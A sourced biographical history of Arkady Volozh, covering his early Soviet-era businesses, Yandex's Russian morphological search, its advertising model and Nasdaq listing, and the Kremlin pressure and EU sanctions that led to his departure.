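# Arkady Volozh: from applied mathematics in Moscow to Yandex and Nebius

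## Applied mathematics and the first companies, 1981 to 1996

Arkady Volozh, born in Soviet Kazakhstan in 1964, co-founded Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, and led its parent company until the European Union sanctioned him in June 2022. He is now founder and chief executive of Nebius Group, which rents computing power to AI developers and which Nebius (2026) describes as an "AI cloud company". Before either company, he sold computers and network equipment and built search software for the Russian language, and Yandex grew out of both lines of work.

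### From Alma-Ata to the pipeline institute

Volozh went to a specialist physics and mathematics school in Alma-Ata, now Almaty. His classmate Ilya Segalovich later co-founded Yandex with him and became its chief technology officer. Both boys won prizes in academic competitions, according to *From startup to IPO*, a history of Yandex by the trade news service East-West Digital News. Both applied to Moscow State University in 1981, but it rejected them.

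Volozh graduated from school with top marks and wanted to study geology. *Success Found Search Engine King*, a 2005 Moscow Times profile based largely on his own recollections, notes that minorities and applicants from outside Moscow found it difficult to get into the capital's top universities. It does not say why Volozh was turned down, so discrimination is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. He instead entered the applied mathematics faculty of the Gubkin institute, Moscow's oil and gas university, while Segalovich took a degree in geophysics elsewhere in the city.

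Volozh graduated in 1986. The Soviet state assigned graduates to their first jobs, and he had to stay in his for at least three years. Russian Life's *Arkady Volozh, scientist*, based on a 2001 interview, describes him as a top student who expected a post at the Academy of Sciences, the state's network of research institutes. The state sent him instead to the computing centre of an institute for pipeline construction. The job suited him better than he had feared, because it gave him what he called "total freedom" and a good deal of practice with large volumes of data.

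It is less clear whether he also did postgraduate research. The main evidence is EWDN's remark that he started his first business "while still a grad student". Neither of the two early interviews mentions a dissertation or a supervisor, and according to both, he was working in his assigned job when the business began. Zonebourse's *Arkady Volozh*, an entry on a French investor-data site, lists only an undergraduate degree, but it is a weak source. Soviet institutes let employees study for a higher degree part-time, so he may have enrolled, but there is no sign that he finished.

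Journalists often call Volozh a mathematician. The Bell, a Russian business outlet, and Coda Story's *Arkady Volozh* both do so, and The Moscow Times (2017) wrote that "two mathematicians" founded Yandex. The Independent's *The Business On...Arkady Volozh, Founder of Yandex* more accurately calls Volozh "an applied mathematics graduate" and Segalovich "a geophysicist by training". The word "mathematician" fits Volozh's education but not his career, which went from a computing centre straight into trade and software.

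### Magistr and CompTek

Private enterprise had been illegal for most of Soviet history, but in 1988 a government decree legalised cooperatives, small businesses owned by their members. Volozh told The Moscow Times that the district office of the Communist Party announced that cooperatives were to be set up, and the head of the pipeline institute told the head of Volozh's department to start one. MoneyWeek's *Arkady Volozh*, which draws on an interview in The Sunday Times, reports that his boss then ordered him to go into business. At 24 he became technical director of the resulting cooperative, Magistr.

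Magistr exported pumpkin seeds from southern Russia and imported personal computers from Austria. Foreign suppliers did not want roubles, which nobody could freely exchange, so anyone who wanted to buy computers abroad first had to sell something there. Computers were scarce enough at home to serve as wages. "We were paid in hardware," Volozh recalled, and his pay for a year was two computers. He left with them in 1989, when his compulsory three years ended, and sold them for $3,600. He told The Moscow Times that he still did not understand how the cooperative had really functioned.

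Volozh's next hardware business came out of English lessons with Robert Stubblebine, a 24-year-old from Boston who was studying Russian in Moscow. A friend had introduced them. When Stubblebine brought a computer magazine to a lesson, Volozh learned that he had already signed some deals to ship PCs to Russia. They founded CompTek in 1989. Stubblebine, whom Volozh remembered as a humanities person and "very strong in sales", registered the name, and Volozh wrote the technical specifications. Volozh became chief executive in 1993.

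That year CompTek also began to move away from PCs because, Volozh told Russian Life, computers had become "consumables", as ordinary as televisions. The company moved into network hardware, wireless links and computer telephony. By 2001 it was Russia's largest supplier of Cisco routers, and Russian Life described it as a $20 million company. Volozh also co-founded InfiNet Wireless, a Russian supplier of wireless networking technology. CompTek matters more to what followed, because it made steady profits and the search software did not for most of the 1990s.

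### Arkadia and the trouble with Russian words

The software began at Arkadia, a separate company that Volozh and the programmer Arkady Borkovsky set up around 1990 to write programs that could search Russian text. Segalovich joined them in 1990, according to The Moscow Times and European University at St. Petersburg's *Meeting with a co-founder of Russian search engine Yandex, Ilya Segalovich* (2013), which adds that he headed the software team. EWDN reports that Volozh recruited him in 1991 for $30 a month. The earlier date is better supported because it appears in the profile for which Volozh was the main source.

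The order of the ventures also varies. The 2005 profile places Arkadia straight after Magistr and before CompTek, while EWDN starts with CompTek and omits Magistr. Renaissance Capital's *Leading Russian Internet Company Yandex Prepares for $1 Billion IPO* (2011) dates Yandex to 1989. The simplest reading is that CompTek started in 1989 and Arkadia about a year later, so the two overlapped almost from the start.

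Arkadia's technical problem was that a Russian word rarely keeps one spelling. A noun changes its ending with its number and its case, meaning its grammatical role in the sentence. Take *станок* (*stanok*), "machine tool", a word that any collection of patents will contain many times over:

| Case | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | станок (*stanok*) | станки (*stanki*) |
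| Genitive ("of") | станка (*stanka*) | станков (*stankov*) |
| Dative ("to") | станку (*stanku*) | станкам (*stankam*) |
| Accusative (object) | станок (*stanok*) | станки (*stanki*) |
| Instrumental ("by", "with") | станком (*stankom*) | станками (*stankami*) |
| Prepositional ("in", "about") | станке (*stanke*) | станках (*stankakh*) |

The twelve slots hold ten different spellings. Suppose a collection contains four titles: *токарный станок* (a lathe), *привод станка* (the drive of a machine tool), *управление станком* (control of a machine tool) and *инструмент для станков* (a tool for machine tools). All four are relevant to someone looking for machine tools, but a program that compares spellings letter by letter returns only the first when given *станок*.

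Removing the ending does not help much, because *станок* loses its *о* in most other forms, and all ten spellings share only the first four letters, *стан*. A search for every word starting with those letters would find the four titles, but also *станция* (station) and *стандарт* (standard).

Morphological search, which matches every grammatical form of a word, solves this with a dictionary:

1. The dictionary lists *станок* once, with its pattern of endings. From the pattern the program generates all ten spellings and links each of them to the headword.
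2. When the program indexes the collection, it looks up every word it meets and files the title under the headword. *Станка*, *станком* and *станков* all lead to *станок*, so the four titles end up in one list.
3. A user types any form, say *станков*. The program looks that up too and arrives at the same headword.
4. It returns the list: four titles, and no stations.

A designer can also get the same result by leaving the index unchanged and having the program search for all ten spellings at once. Either way, the hard part is building the dictionary, and the program then only has to look words up. Pavel Šmerk, a computer scientist at Masaryk University in Brno, describes this as one of the standard choices for inflected languages: generate all the forms beforehand and accept a large dictionary to keep the analysis very simple.

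In 1990, a large dictionary was difficult to fit in a computer's memory. A plain list of 100,000 words with ten forms each would contain a million spellings, too many for the 640 kilobytes that programs could normally use at most under MS-DOS, the operating system for which Arkadia wrote its first products. Programmers get round this by storing each stem once and sharing sets of endings between words that inflect alike.

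The method has two problems that more memory cannot fix. Some spellings belong to more than one word. For example, *стали* can mean "of steel" or "they became", and a lookup alone cannot determine which meaning applies in a patent. Every dictionary also lacks some words, especially surnames and new technical terms. A program can guess how an unlisted word inflects from similar words in the dictionary. Segalovich (2003), in *A Fast Morphological Algorithm with Unknown Word Guessing Induced by a Dictionary*, later published a method of this kind for web search.

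Much of the linguistic knowledge came from outside the company. According to Polyak (2024), *Субъективные заметки о поисковых системах* ("Subjective Notes on Search Engines"), the team acquired a licensed electronic copy of Andrei Zaliznyak's grammatical dictionary of Russian from the Academy of Sciences. The dictionary covers about 100,000 words and took many years of scholarship. The developers later worked with the linguist Yuri Apresyan's group at the Academy's Institute for Information Transmission Problems. The timeline in EWDN's *From startup to IPO* dates the joint programme with that institute to 1993, so Arkadia's earliest products probably handled grammar less well than the later ones.

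Sources disagree about how much of the program Volozh wrote. EWDN credits him personally with the first search systems, though its own timeline credits Arkadia. MoneyWeek reports that he worked with linguists on the software during the 1990s. Polyak, a Moscow researcher who later worked with Yandex on its web catalogue, attributes the search algorithm that became Yandex's prototype to Borkovsky, and the first version of the search engine to Segalovich. Polyak was close to the later company but does not claim to have seen Arkadia's work firsthand. Still, his account fits the division of labour that others describe at Yandex, where Segalovich ran the technology and Volozh the business. Volozh started the company, found the people and took some part in the product, but the evidence that he was its principal programmer is weak.

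### What sold, and the name Yandex

Yandex's *History*, the company's own chronology, lists three early Arkadia programs under 1990: one for searching the Bible, one for a classifier of goods and services, and one for the international classifier of patents. A patent classifier is a long hierarchical catalogue of technical fields. Anyone filing or checking an invention has to find the right heading in it, a task that is tedious on paper and well suited to a search program. Only the patent program "achieved some sales success". The EWDN timeline places the Bible program in 1994, after the work with the Academy's linguists. The company's date is preferable, though a simple version in 1990 and a fuller one in 1994 would explain both dates.

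In 1993 Arkadia became part of CompTek, where Segalovich ran the retrieval systems department until 2000. The move put Volozh's hardware trade and software project in the same company, where the first could support the second financially. "Losses were not huge, so it was a pity to close it down," Volozh told Russian Life of the search business.

The Academy's Institute of World Literature also commissioned a searchable edition of the complete works of the playwright Alexander Griboyedov, this time for Windows. EWDN reports that the order included Pushkin as well and that the fee was $20,000, several hundred times the monthly wage it gives for Segalovich in 1991. It considers the payment critical to the team's survival, which doesn't quite fit Volozh's remark about small losses. CompTek could perhaps have covered the losses, but the fee would have made it easier to justify keeping the programmers.

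The name also dates from 1993. According to Yandex, Segalovich wrote down words that described the program and kept returning to "search" and "index", until he and Volozh arrived at "yet another indexer", shortened to Yandex. Volozh replaced the first two letters with the Russian letter *Я*, which sounds like "ya" and means "I" in Russian, so the early spelling was *Яndex*. O'Reilly's *Ilya Segalovich*, the introduction to a published interview with him, also gives 1993. The EWDN timeline lists the coinage under 1996, probably because the public first saw the name then.

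In October 1996 CompTek announced the first products to carry the Yandex name at the Netcom '96 trade show. Yandex.Site let website owners offer a search of their pages, and Yandex.Dict added morphological matching to queries. CompTek also tried to sell the underlying technology to Infoart and to Rambler, an early Russian search engine whose software did not handle Russian word forms. Volozh recalled in 2007 that nobody wanted it, "not for $50,000, nor for $15,000". CompTek used the technology to build its own public search site, yandex.ru, which opened in September 1997.

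## Yandex from search engine to listed company, 1997 to 2021

### The launch of yandex.ru

Since nobody would buy its search technology, CompTek could earn money from it only by running a search service itself. Segalovich had already seen AltaVista, an American search engine launched in December 1995, which accepted Russian queries but handled them crudely. In a late lecture that Polyak quotes, Segalovich recalled realising that his team could do the same "and even better".

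When CompTek was building Yandex, the whole Russian web came to about 5,000 sites and 4 gigabytes of text. According to EWDN, CompTek indexed it with three servers that cost $10,000. The company unveiled the site on 23 September 1997 at Softool, a Moscow software exhibition, where visitors took turns typing questions into a demonstration computer.

Morphological search was the main attraction, but the first version also ranked its results, partly by the distance between the query words. For the query *токарный станок* (lathe), a page with the two words side by side is more likely to be relevant than one with the words several paragraphs apart. The program also took account of how often a word occurred on a page. It left out duplicates, which were common because Russian sites often published the same page in several character encodings.

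Yandex's better search results were slow to attract users. At the start of 2000, yandex.ru had fewer than 50,000 visitors a day and ranked fourth among five Russian search engines. Its revenue for 1999 was about $72,000.

### Who founded Yandex

The list of founders varies because "Yandex" can mean a program, a website or a company. An October 2021 version of Wikipedia's *Yandex* credits Volozh, Borkovsky and Segalovich, which makes sense if the history begins with Arkadia's software. Polyak begins with the website and counts Elena Kolmanovskaya, its first editor-in-chief, as a co-founder alongside Volozh and Segalovich. She presented the search engine with them at Softool and later shaped the company's public image. Yandex names "the shareholders of CompTek" as the founders of the company, which was registered in 2000.

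Yandex's *Form 20-F* for 2011, its annual report to American regulators, calls Volozh the company's "principal founder" and Segalovich "one of our co-founders". This is the most useful description of who founded Yandex, because only those two have a documented part in the software, the website and the company. Borkovsky was involved mainly in Arkadia, though he headed Yandex's research laboratory in California from 2008.

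### The investment of 2000

Volozh was still running CompTek when he began looking for money for the search engine. He and his partners had already turned down a 1999 offer from the internet investor Yuri Milner. Talks with Baring Vostok, a private equity firm that invested in Russia, took seven months and ended in April 2000, during the dot-com crash.

The buyer was ru-Net Holdings, an investment company whose founder and largest shareholder was a Baring Vostok fund. It paid $5.28 million for 35.72% of Yandex, valuing the company at about $14.8 million, roughly 200 times its revenue the previous year. Elena Ivashentseva, the Baring Vostok partner who managed the investment, later said the firm's own investors "en masse demanded" that it get rid of the stake.

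CompTek spun off Yandex under the deal. EWDN reports that CompTek kept control and that managers and developers also received shares. Volozh gave up his post at CompTek to become chief executive of Yandex, which was losing money. Yandex did not need to raise capital again until it listed its shares 11 years later.

### How search advertising made money

In 1998 Yandex showed its first contextual advertisement, one chosen to match the user's search. The banner read "Your kitty would buy Cisco", a play on a cat-food slogan. CompTek, Yandex's parent company, sold Cisco equipment, so it was probably the first advertiser.

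In 2001 the company opened Yandex.Direct, which let businesses place such advertisements themselves. More than 2,500 did so in the first year. They paid each time Yandex displayed an advertisement, whether or not anyone clicked. In August 2002 revenue exceeded costs for the first time, a year earlier than planned, and Yandex attributes this to contextual advertising.

Yandex broke even before it introduced the advertising auction, so the auction helps to explain its later growth but not how it broke even. EWDN describes Yandex.Direct as auction-based from 2001, but the company's own chronology dates both the auction and payment per click to 2003. The chronology is the better source here because it also includes how advertisers paid before the change.

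Paying per click let advertisers work out what a visitor was worth to them. If a shop makes 800 roubles on each sale and one visitor in 50 buys something, it can pay up to 16 roubles a click without losing money. A rival with better margins can afford more, so the two bid against each other. Yandex then gets a price close to what the traffic is worth without having to set one for every possible query.

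In 2015 Yandex.Direct adopted a more elaborate method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each advertiser pays for the clicks that its presence costs the others. Imagine two advertising slots, one bringing 100 clicks and the other 40, and three advertisers who value a click at 10, 6 and 4 roubles:

| Advertiser | Value of a click | Clicks received | Loss to the others | Price per click |
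|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 roubles | 100 | 520 roubles | 5.20 roubles |
| B | 6 roubles | 40 | 160 roubles | 4 roubles |
| C | 4 roubles | 0 | none | none |

Without A, B would move up and gain 60 clicks worth 360 roubles, and C would get 40 clicks worth 160, so A pays 520 roubles. B pays 160 roubles, the value of the 40 clicks that C misses. Under these rules an advertiser gains nothing by bidding less than a click is worth to it, so it has no incentive to keep adjusting its bids in search of a bargain.

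Yandex's sales reached $18 million in 2004, ten times the figure for 2002, and net income was $7 million. From 2005 the company also placed advertisements on other people's sites and split the income equally with the owners. Revenue grew from 4.2 billion roubles in 2007 to 20 billion in 2011, when net profit was 5.8 billion. Advertising made up more than 97% of revenue from 2009 to 2011.

Yandex became the most visited Russian portal in 2003. Polyak attributes this partly to the failures of Rambler and Aport, which had led the market at the turn of the century.

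### Google's offer

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, offered to buy Yandex soon after it became profitable. Mironenko's *Yandex*, a history of the company for The Bell, dates the offer to the end of 2003. The Moscow Times' *Arkady Volozh's Second Act* also gives 2003, while EWDN gives 2004. The end of 2003 is the best date, since an offer made in December could easily have led to talks in the new year.

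Only The Moscow Times gives a price, $130 million. This figure is plausible because Mironenko writes that Yandex's value rose tenfold in the three years after the first investment, which would put it at about $150 million.

The founders also held talks with Microsoft and Yahoo but decided that selling would end Yandex as a company. Yandex investor Leonid Boguslavsky recalled that Google looked at Yandex as Walmart would look at "a market stall". According to EWDN, the founders did not want to manage a small regional division of someone else's business.

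Google then competed with them directly. It had offered a Russian-language search engine since 2001, but it opened a Moscow office and introduced morphological search only in 2006. In 2011 Yandex still had 63% of Russian search traffic and Google 23%. Refusing to sell also paid off financially, since the stock market valued Yandex at about 60 times Google's reported offer when Yandex listed.

### The Nasdaq listing

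Yandex began discussing a listing in 2006 and postponed one in the autumn of 2008, when markets were falling. By the time it tried again, the state-controlled bank Sberbank held a golden share in Yandex's Dutch parent, Yandex N.V.

The company first proposed a price of $20 to $22 a share, but strong demand let it charge $25. Volozh rang the opening bell on 24 May 2011. The offering comprised 52,174,088 shares and raised $1.304 billion, according to Yandex's *Issuer Free Writing Prospectus* (2011). The banks managing the sale also had an over-allotment option, the right to buy extra shares at the offer price. Reuters' *Yandex over-allotment option takes IPO to $1.43 billion* (2011) reports that they used all of it three days later.

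| Seller | Main offering | Over-allotment | Total before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex N.V. | 15,400,000 shares, $385.0 million | 1,540,000 shares, $38.5 million | $423.5 million |
| Existing shareholders | 36,774,088 shares, $919.4 million | 3,677,405 shares, $91.9 million | $1,011.3 million |
| Both | 52,174,088 shares, $1,304.4 million | 5,217,405 shares, $130.4 million | $1,434.8 million |

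Yandex received less than a third of the $1.3 billion and planned to spend that money on servers, data centres and acquisitions. The rest went to investors and founders selling part of their holdings, so reports that Yandex "raised" $1.3 billion are misleading.

Yandex's listing was the largest in America by an internet company since Google's in 2004. The shares rose 55% on the first day, and Renaissance Capital's *Russian search engine Yandex jumps 55 percent in NASDAQ debut* (2011) puts the company's value at $8.4 billion even at the offer price. By the end of December the shares had fallen to $19.70, well below what the first buyers had paid.

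### Class A and Class B shares

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Founders and early investors mostly held Class B shares, which carry ten. Anyone who wanted to sell Class B shares on Nasdaq first had to convert them into Class A shares. (Each conversion also produced a Class C share, a technical by-product that the company later bought back.)

If an investor sold a million Class B shares, conversion reduced their ten million votes to one million, which increased the voting power of holders who kept their shares. Baring Vostok could therefore plan to sell 6.2 million shares in the listing and still expect its voting power to rise by about one percentage point, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex IPO Getting Under Way in New York* reported.

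Volozh planned to sell 4.1 million shares, worth about $102 million at the offer price, and Segalovich 820,000. In February 2012 Volozh still had 40.1 million shares, all Class B. They made up about 12% of the company's Class A and Class B shares but gave him 22.55% of the votes.

Press reports from the time give Volozh a larger stake. *Russian search engine Yandex seeks $1 billion Nasdaq IPO*, a Reuters story reposted by RUSSOFT, puts it at 19.77% before the listing. Adding the 4.1 million shares back to his 2012 holding gives 44.2 million, about 14.5% of the roughly 304 million shares that existed before the sale. The same calculation gives Segalovich 3%, compared with a reported 4.14%. The press figures were most likely percentages of the votes, since some early investors already held Class A shares.

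Even with ten votes a share, Volozh could not control Yandex alone. Baring Vostok held 29.88% of the votes, more than he did. An agreement among shareholders who together held about 81% of the votes protected his position. They promised to support the board's nominees for director and to oppose any attempt to abolish the two classes of shares.

Existing shareholders sold another 24.3 million shares in March 2013. The sellers apparently included Segalovich and Belka Holdings, a company Volozh owned, since Yandex (2013) names both in its announcement.

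### Volozh, Segalovich and the running of the company

Segalovich was chief technology officer and a director from 2000. *Yandex, a Russian Success Story and Putin's High-Tech Tiger* (Osetinskaya, 2017) describes Volozh as the business strategist and Segalovich, who was responsible for the programming, as the company's "beating heart and engine". Segalovich also helped create both the National Corpus of the Russian Language, a large collection of texts for linguistic research, and a seminar where Russian developers compared their search systems. He died of cancer in July 2013.

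Despite the division, Volozh took a close interest in the products. Greg Abovsky, a former chief financial officer and chief operating officer of Yandex, told The Moscow Times that he was "a great productologist" who would sometimes "rip people to shreds" over the design of a button. At other times he was very proud of what they had made. Abovsky also remembered him as more of a peer than a boss, "like a player-coach almost".

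The newspaper itself, after interviewing nearly a dozen associates, employees and observers, described Volozh as a "soft-spoken delegator". That is hard to reconcile with the shouting over buttons, though a manager can delegate most decisions and still be fierce about the few he cares about. Abovsky recalled that Volozh regularly moved managers into new jobs to teach them other parts of the business, and compared this to flipping a hamburger often enough. Alexander Laryanovskiy, who worked on the company's international expansion, called him energetic and proactive. These recollections come from people who mostly liked him, but Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex News who strongly criticises his dealings with the Kremlin, also calls him "brilliant" and "charismatic".

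In 2014 Volozh handed day-to-day management of the Russian operating company to other managers but remained chief executive of the Dutch parent, Yandex N.V. Osetinskaya writes that he became chief executive of the Dutch group at that point, but the 2011 annual report already lists him in that post, and Nebius dates his time as head of the group from 2000 to 2022.

He also remained an executive director. At the annual meeting in May 2014, shareholders cast 863.7 million votes for reappointing him for three years and 1.1 million against (Yandex, 2014). By October 2021 the group had a deputy chief executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan. A source close to Volozh's later negotiations told Coda Story that he had no intention of returning to Russia. According to the same article, his main interest in recent years had been newer technology, such as artificial intelligence.

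### Machine learning

Yandex's work in this field began with search and the training of specialists. The company's chronology does not say who proposed or designed each project, so it is safer to credit Volozh with leading the company that paid for them than with the technical work. The main ones were:

- **The School of Data Analysis (2007)** taught data analysis in free two-year courses. It opened in Moscow and later had branches in other Russian cities, Belarus, Ukraine and Israel.
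- **MatrixNet (2009)** learned how to rank search results from many more signals, and combinations of signals, than the earlier system could handle.
- **CatBoost (2017)**, MatrixNet's successor, was a free, open-source library that other developers could use to make predictions from their own data.
- **The self-driving tests (2017)** put two cars with sensors on a set route, where they had to recognise and avoid obstacles.

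CatBoost uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each a short series of questions about the data. If human assessors rate a web page 4 out of 5 for a query and the first tree predicts 3, the second tree learns to predict the missing 1. If it predicts 0.6, the third works on the remaining 0.4, and the program adds the trees' predictions together. CatBoost can also use categories such as dog breeds or cloud types directly, whereas many other programs need someone to convert them to numbers first.

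These methods proved useful outside search. Yandex gave physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, access to MatrixNet. In 2014 it opened a computer science faculty with Moscow's Higher School of Economics. The search engine began to use neural networks in 2016 to match queries with page titles by meaning, and a year later it could compare queries with the whole page. Yandex's driverless cars moved from a test route to a public taxi trial in 2018, in the Russian technology centres of Innopolis and Skolkovo.

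### Outside investments and the 2021 peak

Volozh also had roles in other technology companies. His biography on the Nebius site lists three:

- He invested in Face.com, an Israeli company that identified people in photographs, and sat on its board. Facebook bought it in 2012.
- He was an early investor in Getir, a Turkish company that promised to deliver groceries in 15 minutes.
- He served on the board of Neurosteer, an American company that makes a wearable device for monitoring brain activity.

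It isn't clear whether the Face.com money was his own. EWDN records that Yandex invested in September 2010, so he may have sat on the board as Yandex's representative. Yandex entered a business similar to Getir's in 2019 with Yandex.Lavka, which also delivered groceries within 15 minutes.

By then Yandex had expanded well beyond search. In 2017 it agreed to combine its taxi business with Uber's in Russia and five neighbouring countries, in a deal that valued the joint company at $3.7 billion. It had also added food delivery, car sharing and smart speakers. Investors were slow to reward the expansion. In September 2017 Yandex's shares traded at about the same price as at the listing, while Google's had tripled over the same period.

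The price rose strongly after that. ThePrint puts the company's highest valuation at about $30 billion but does not date it. MoneyWeek reported in spring 2022 that the shares had lost nearly 80% since November, a fall of more than $20 billion. That implies a value of at least $25 billion in November 2021, so the peak almost certainly came in or around that month.

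## The Russian state, EU sanctions and the departure from Yandex

By late 2021, when Yandex reached its highest value, bodies acceptable to the Kremlin had held a veto over its ownership for 12 years. The veto dates back to the company's first attempt to go public, in 2008.

### Usmanov's bid and the golden share

While Yandex was preparing that listing, officials privately told its founders that the company was strategically important but had the "wrong" shareholders, meaning Western ones, according to Mironenko, citing the Russian news site RBC. In the summer of 2008 Alisher Usmanov, a metals billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, tried to buy a stake in the company. He wanted 10%, according to *Yandex Warns of Oligarch Takeover* (Razumovskaya, 2011). Usmanov had just bought into Digital Sky Technologies, the investment fund that controlled the internet company Mail.ru. Another large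 portal, Rambler, ended up with a banker close to the presidential administration, which left Yandex as the only big independent company on the Russian internet, according to *How the Kremlin Subjugated Yandex* (Marin, 2023).

Both men later described the episode. Volozh said in 2014 that the state had been asking itself "who are these people? Can they be trusted?", while would-be buyers whispered to it that they were the ones to trust. Usmanov told Forbes in 2012 that Volozh had been scared, and that "apparently my energy had that effect on him". The two accounts are compatible, since a businessman has reason to fear a buyer who may have government backing. Yandex's shareholders turned Usmanov down.

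The Kremlin was also unhappy with what people were reading online about Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. After the war, Vladislav Surkov, a powerful presidential aide, came to Yandex's offices with a list of questions about how its news service worked. Volozh then brought in Alexander Voloshin, who had run Boris Yeltsin's administration, as a go-between. The golden share dealt only with the Kremlin's worries about Yandex's owners, not its worries about the headlines.

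Yandex held a tender for the share among several state companies. The Moscow Times reported that Sberbank won because it was state-run and had no direct interest in the internet or the media. Sberbank paid one euro. Mironenko dates the sale to the spring of 2009, but the company announced it on 23 September, so the parties may have agreed on it some months earlier.

The share let Sberbank stop any holder, or group of related holders, from building up more than 25% of Yandex N.V. Yandex (2009) stressed that it gave the bank no influence over operating decisions and no seat on the board. Sberbank also could not force a sale or choose a buyer. The veto gave Volozh some protection against a hostile takeover, but not against a bidder the Kremlin favoured, because the state controlled Sberbank.

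Even with the share in place, Yandex warned investors in its 2011 prospectus that "so-called 'oligarchs'" sometimes used government connections to take control of attractive businesses, and that others might see a political agenda in its news service. One analyst dismissed the warnings, saying that "even aliens could be put on the risks list". But Razumovskaya points out that Mail.ru Group, which had listed in London a few months earlier, had included no such warnings.

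### The Public Interest Foundation

In October 2018 Sberbank proposed to buy up to 30% of Yandex. Two people told The Bell that the bank presented its offer as protection against influential figures who were interested in the company. The proposal exposed a weakness in the 2009 arrangement, because Sberbank, which held the veto, was now the bidder, and 30% was above the limit it was supposed to enforce.

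Yandex faced a new threat in 2019, when Russian lawmakers introduced a bill to cap foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20%. The bill's author was open about targeting Yandex. Foreign investors owned around 80% of the company in 2022, according to *EU keeps market guessing with designation of Arkady Volozh* (Normanton, 2022), so a 20% cap would have forced most of them to sell. Lawmakers later raised the proposed cap to 49%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*.

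Yandex had by then been discussing a new structure for more than a year. Cordell (2019), in *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns*, describes the result as a deal with the government. The board proposed it on 18 November 2019 and shareholders approved it on 20 December. A new Public Interest Foundation took over the golden share, with wider powers:

| Subject | Sberbank, from 2009 | Public Interest Foundation, from 2019 |
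|---|---|---|
| Large holdings | Could block any above 25% | Could block any of 10% or more, by votes or economic interest |
| Board of directors | No seats | Two of twelve directors |
| Sale of important intellectual property | No veto | Veto |
| Transfer of Russian users' personal data to foreign companies | No veto | Veto |

The foundation followed the model of the Dutch *stichting*, a legal body without owners that companies often use as a defence against takeovers. Eleven Russian citizens ran it, as Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported in *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*. They came from universities, non-profit organisations and Yandex's management, including Volozh.

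Volozh called the foundation "golden share 2.0", according to ITMO News, the news service of a St Petersburg university. He meant that neither a foreign investor nor a Russian business group could buy the company. He also promised not to sell 95% of his shares for two years and announced that he would move all of them into a family trust. In a letter to staff, quoted by Meduza (2019), he wrote that the structure should last for many years, "so we aren't shaken by external events".

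The share price jumped 12% when Yandex announced the change, and 99% of the shareholders who voted backed it. The Bloomberg columnist Leonid Bershidsky suggested that Silicon Valley might copy the arrangement. Mironenko is more critical, writing that Yandex handed the state still more control through a body that the Kremlin had approved. Both judgements are fair. The foundation was better for Yandex than the bill would have been, because foreign shareholders kept their stakes and the board kept control of the business, but it also gave a body that the Kremlin trusted powers that Sberbank had never had.

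### Yandex News and search

None of these arrangements gave the state a formal say in what Yandex displayed. The state instead exerted pressure through laws and phone calls, mainly on Yandex News, which grouped articles from many publications into stories and placed the top five on Yandex's home page. Managers maintained that censorship was impossible because an algorithm selected the stories.

Lev Gershenzon, who used to run the service, gave The Moscow Times a counterexample. In 2010 he had a call from the office of Mikhail Mishustin, then the newly appointed head of the tax service and later prime minister. An official there made what Gershenzon called "very specific demands" to remove some negative results about Mishustin. The request went up to Yandex's senior leadership, who decided to alter the results. Gershenzon said Volozh was not directly involved, but he considers the episode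 typical of the concessions Yandex made under Volozh. It was one reason Gershenzon wanted to leave.

This is the recollection of one man, a critic of Volozh. But he received the call himself, and the rest of his account is more credible because he is careful to clear Volozh of direct involvement.

Yandex said in its defence that it had to obey Russian law. A 2016 law made news aggregators liable for false reports that they took from unregistered publications, so in practice Yandex News stopped using those publications. This could change the headlines without anyone altering the algorithm. Suppose an aggregator ranks stories by the number of outlets covering them, and 30 independent outlets report on a protest while 20 pro-government ones report on a new bridge. The protest ranks first. If 25 of the independent outlets are not on the state's register, only five reports on the protest count,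 and the bridge ranks first instead.

The law cannot explain everything, because it did not exist in 2010. Neither did the 2015 law that let people have unwanted information about themselves removed from search results without a court decision. Marin also writes that a leak of the service's source code and an investigation by the news site Meduza together confirmed that Yandex kept an approved list of outlets for its home page.

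Volozh said little in public about politics, although Segalovich joined the street protests for clean elections. Volozh told Wired in 2017 that he had no friction with the state, "just like I don't have friction with the weather". Gershenzon describes Volozh's position as a trade in which Yandex could keep growing in Russia as long as influential officials were "maybe not happy, but at least okay" with it.

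The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made that trade much harder to defend. Registered media now had to call the war a "special operation", and Yandex News filled up with pro-Kremlin coverage. An industry insider told Normanton that the service had been fairly harmless but "became toxic" after 24 February. About a third of the leaders in one former manager's team resigned, some because they believed Yandex was spreading pro-war propaganda. Yandex's search engine also stopped showing links to Facebook and Instagram, which Russia had banned, and to independent news sites such as Meduza and Mediazona.

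Within days of the invasion, Yandex announced that it was looking to get rid of its news service. It sold the service and its home page, yandex.ru, to VK, the former Mail.ru Group. The Moscow Times places the sale in the first months of the war, but the service was still on Yandex's home page in mid-June, so the handover probably came after Volozh had left. The sale ended Yandex's role in the news business but did not make the news any freer. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How the Kremlin Turned Tech Whiz-Kid VK Into a Loss-Making State Corporation*, argues that VK has since neglected its commercial ventures to carry out the Kremlin's online agenda. The EU has now sanctioned VK as well.

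### The EU listing and the resignation

The EU first sanctioned a Yandex manager in March 2022, when it listed Tigran Khudaverdyan, the deputy chief executive responsible for news (Fortune, 2022). It added Volozh on 3 June, along with 64 other people and 18 organisations, in a list that began with army officers from the brigade accused of the killings in Bucha. His listing is in Implementing Regulation 2022/878 and Decision 2022/883. Some websites wrongly cite Regulation 2022/876, which concerns Belarus (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, *Sanctions Package Adopted 3 June 2022*).

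A listing freezes a person's assets in the EU and forbids anyone there to provide them with money or economic resources. In Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/883* (2022), the member states' governments gave three legal grounds for imposing this on Volozh:

- He was a "leading businessperson" in sectors that provided substantial revenue to the Russian government.
- As founder and chief executive of Yandex, he supported that government "materially or financially".
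- He was responsible for supporting actions or policies that undermined Ukraine's territorial integrity, sovereignty and independence.

To support these, the Council claimed that state-owned banks, including Sberbank and VTB, held shares in Yandex, and that the government could veto the sale of important intellectual property and the transfer of user data through the Public Interest Foundation. It also said that Yandex promoted state media in its search results and demoted or removed content critical of the Kremlin.

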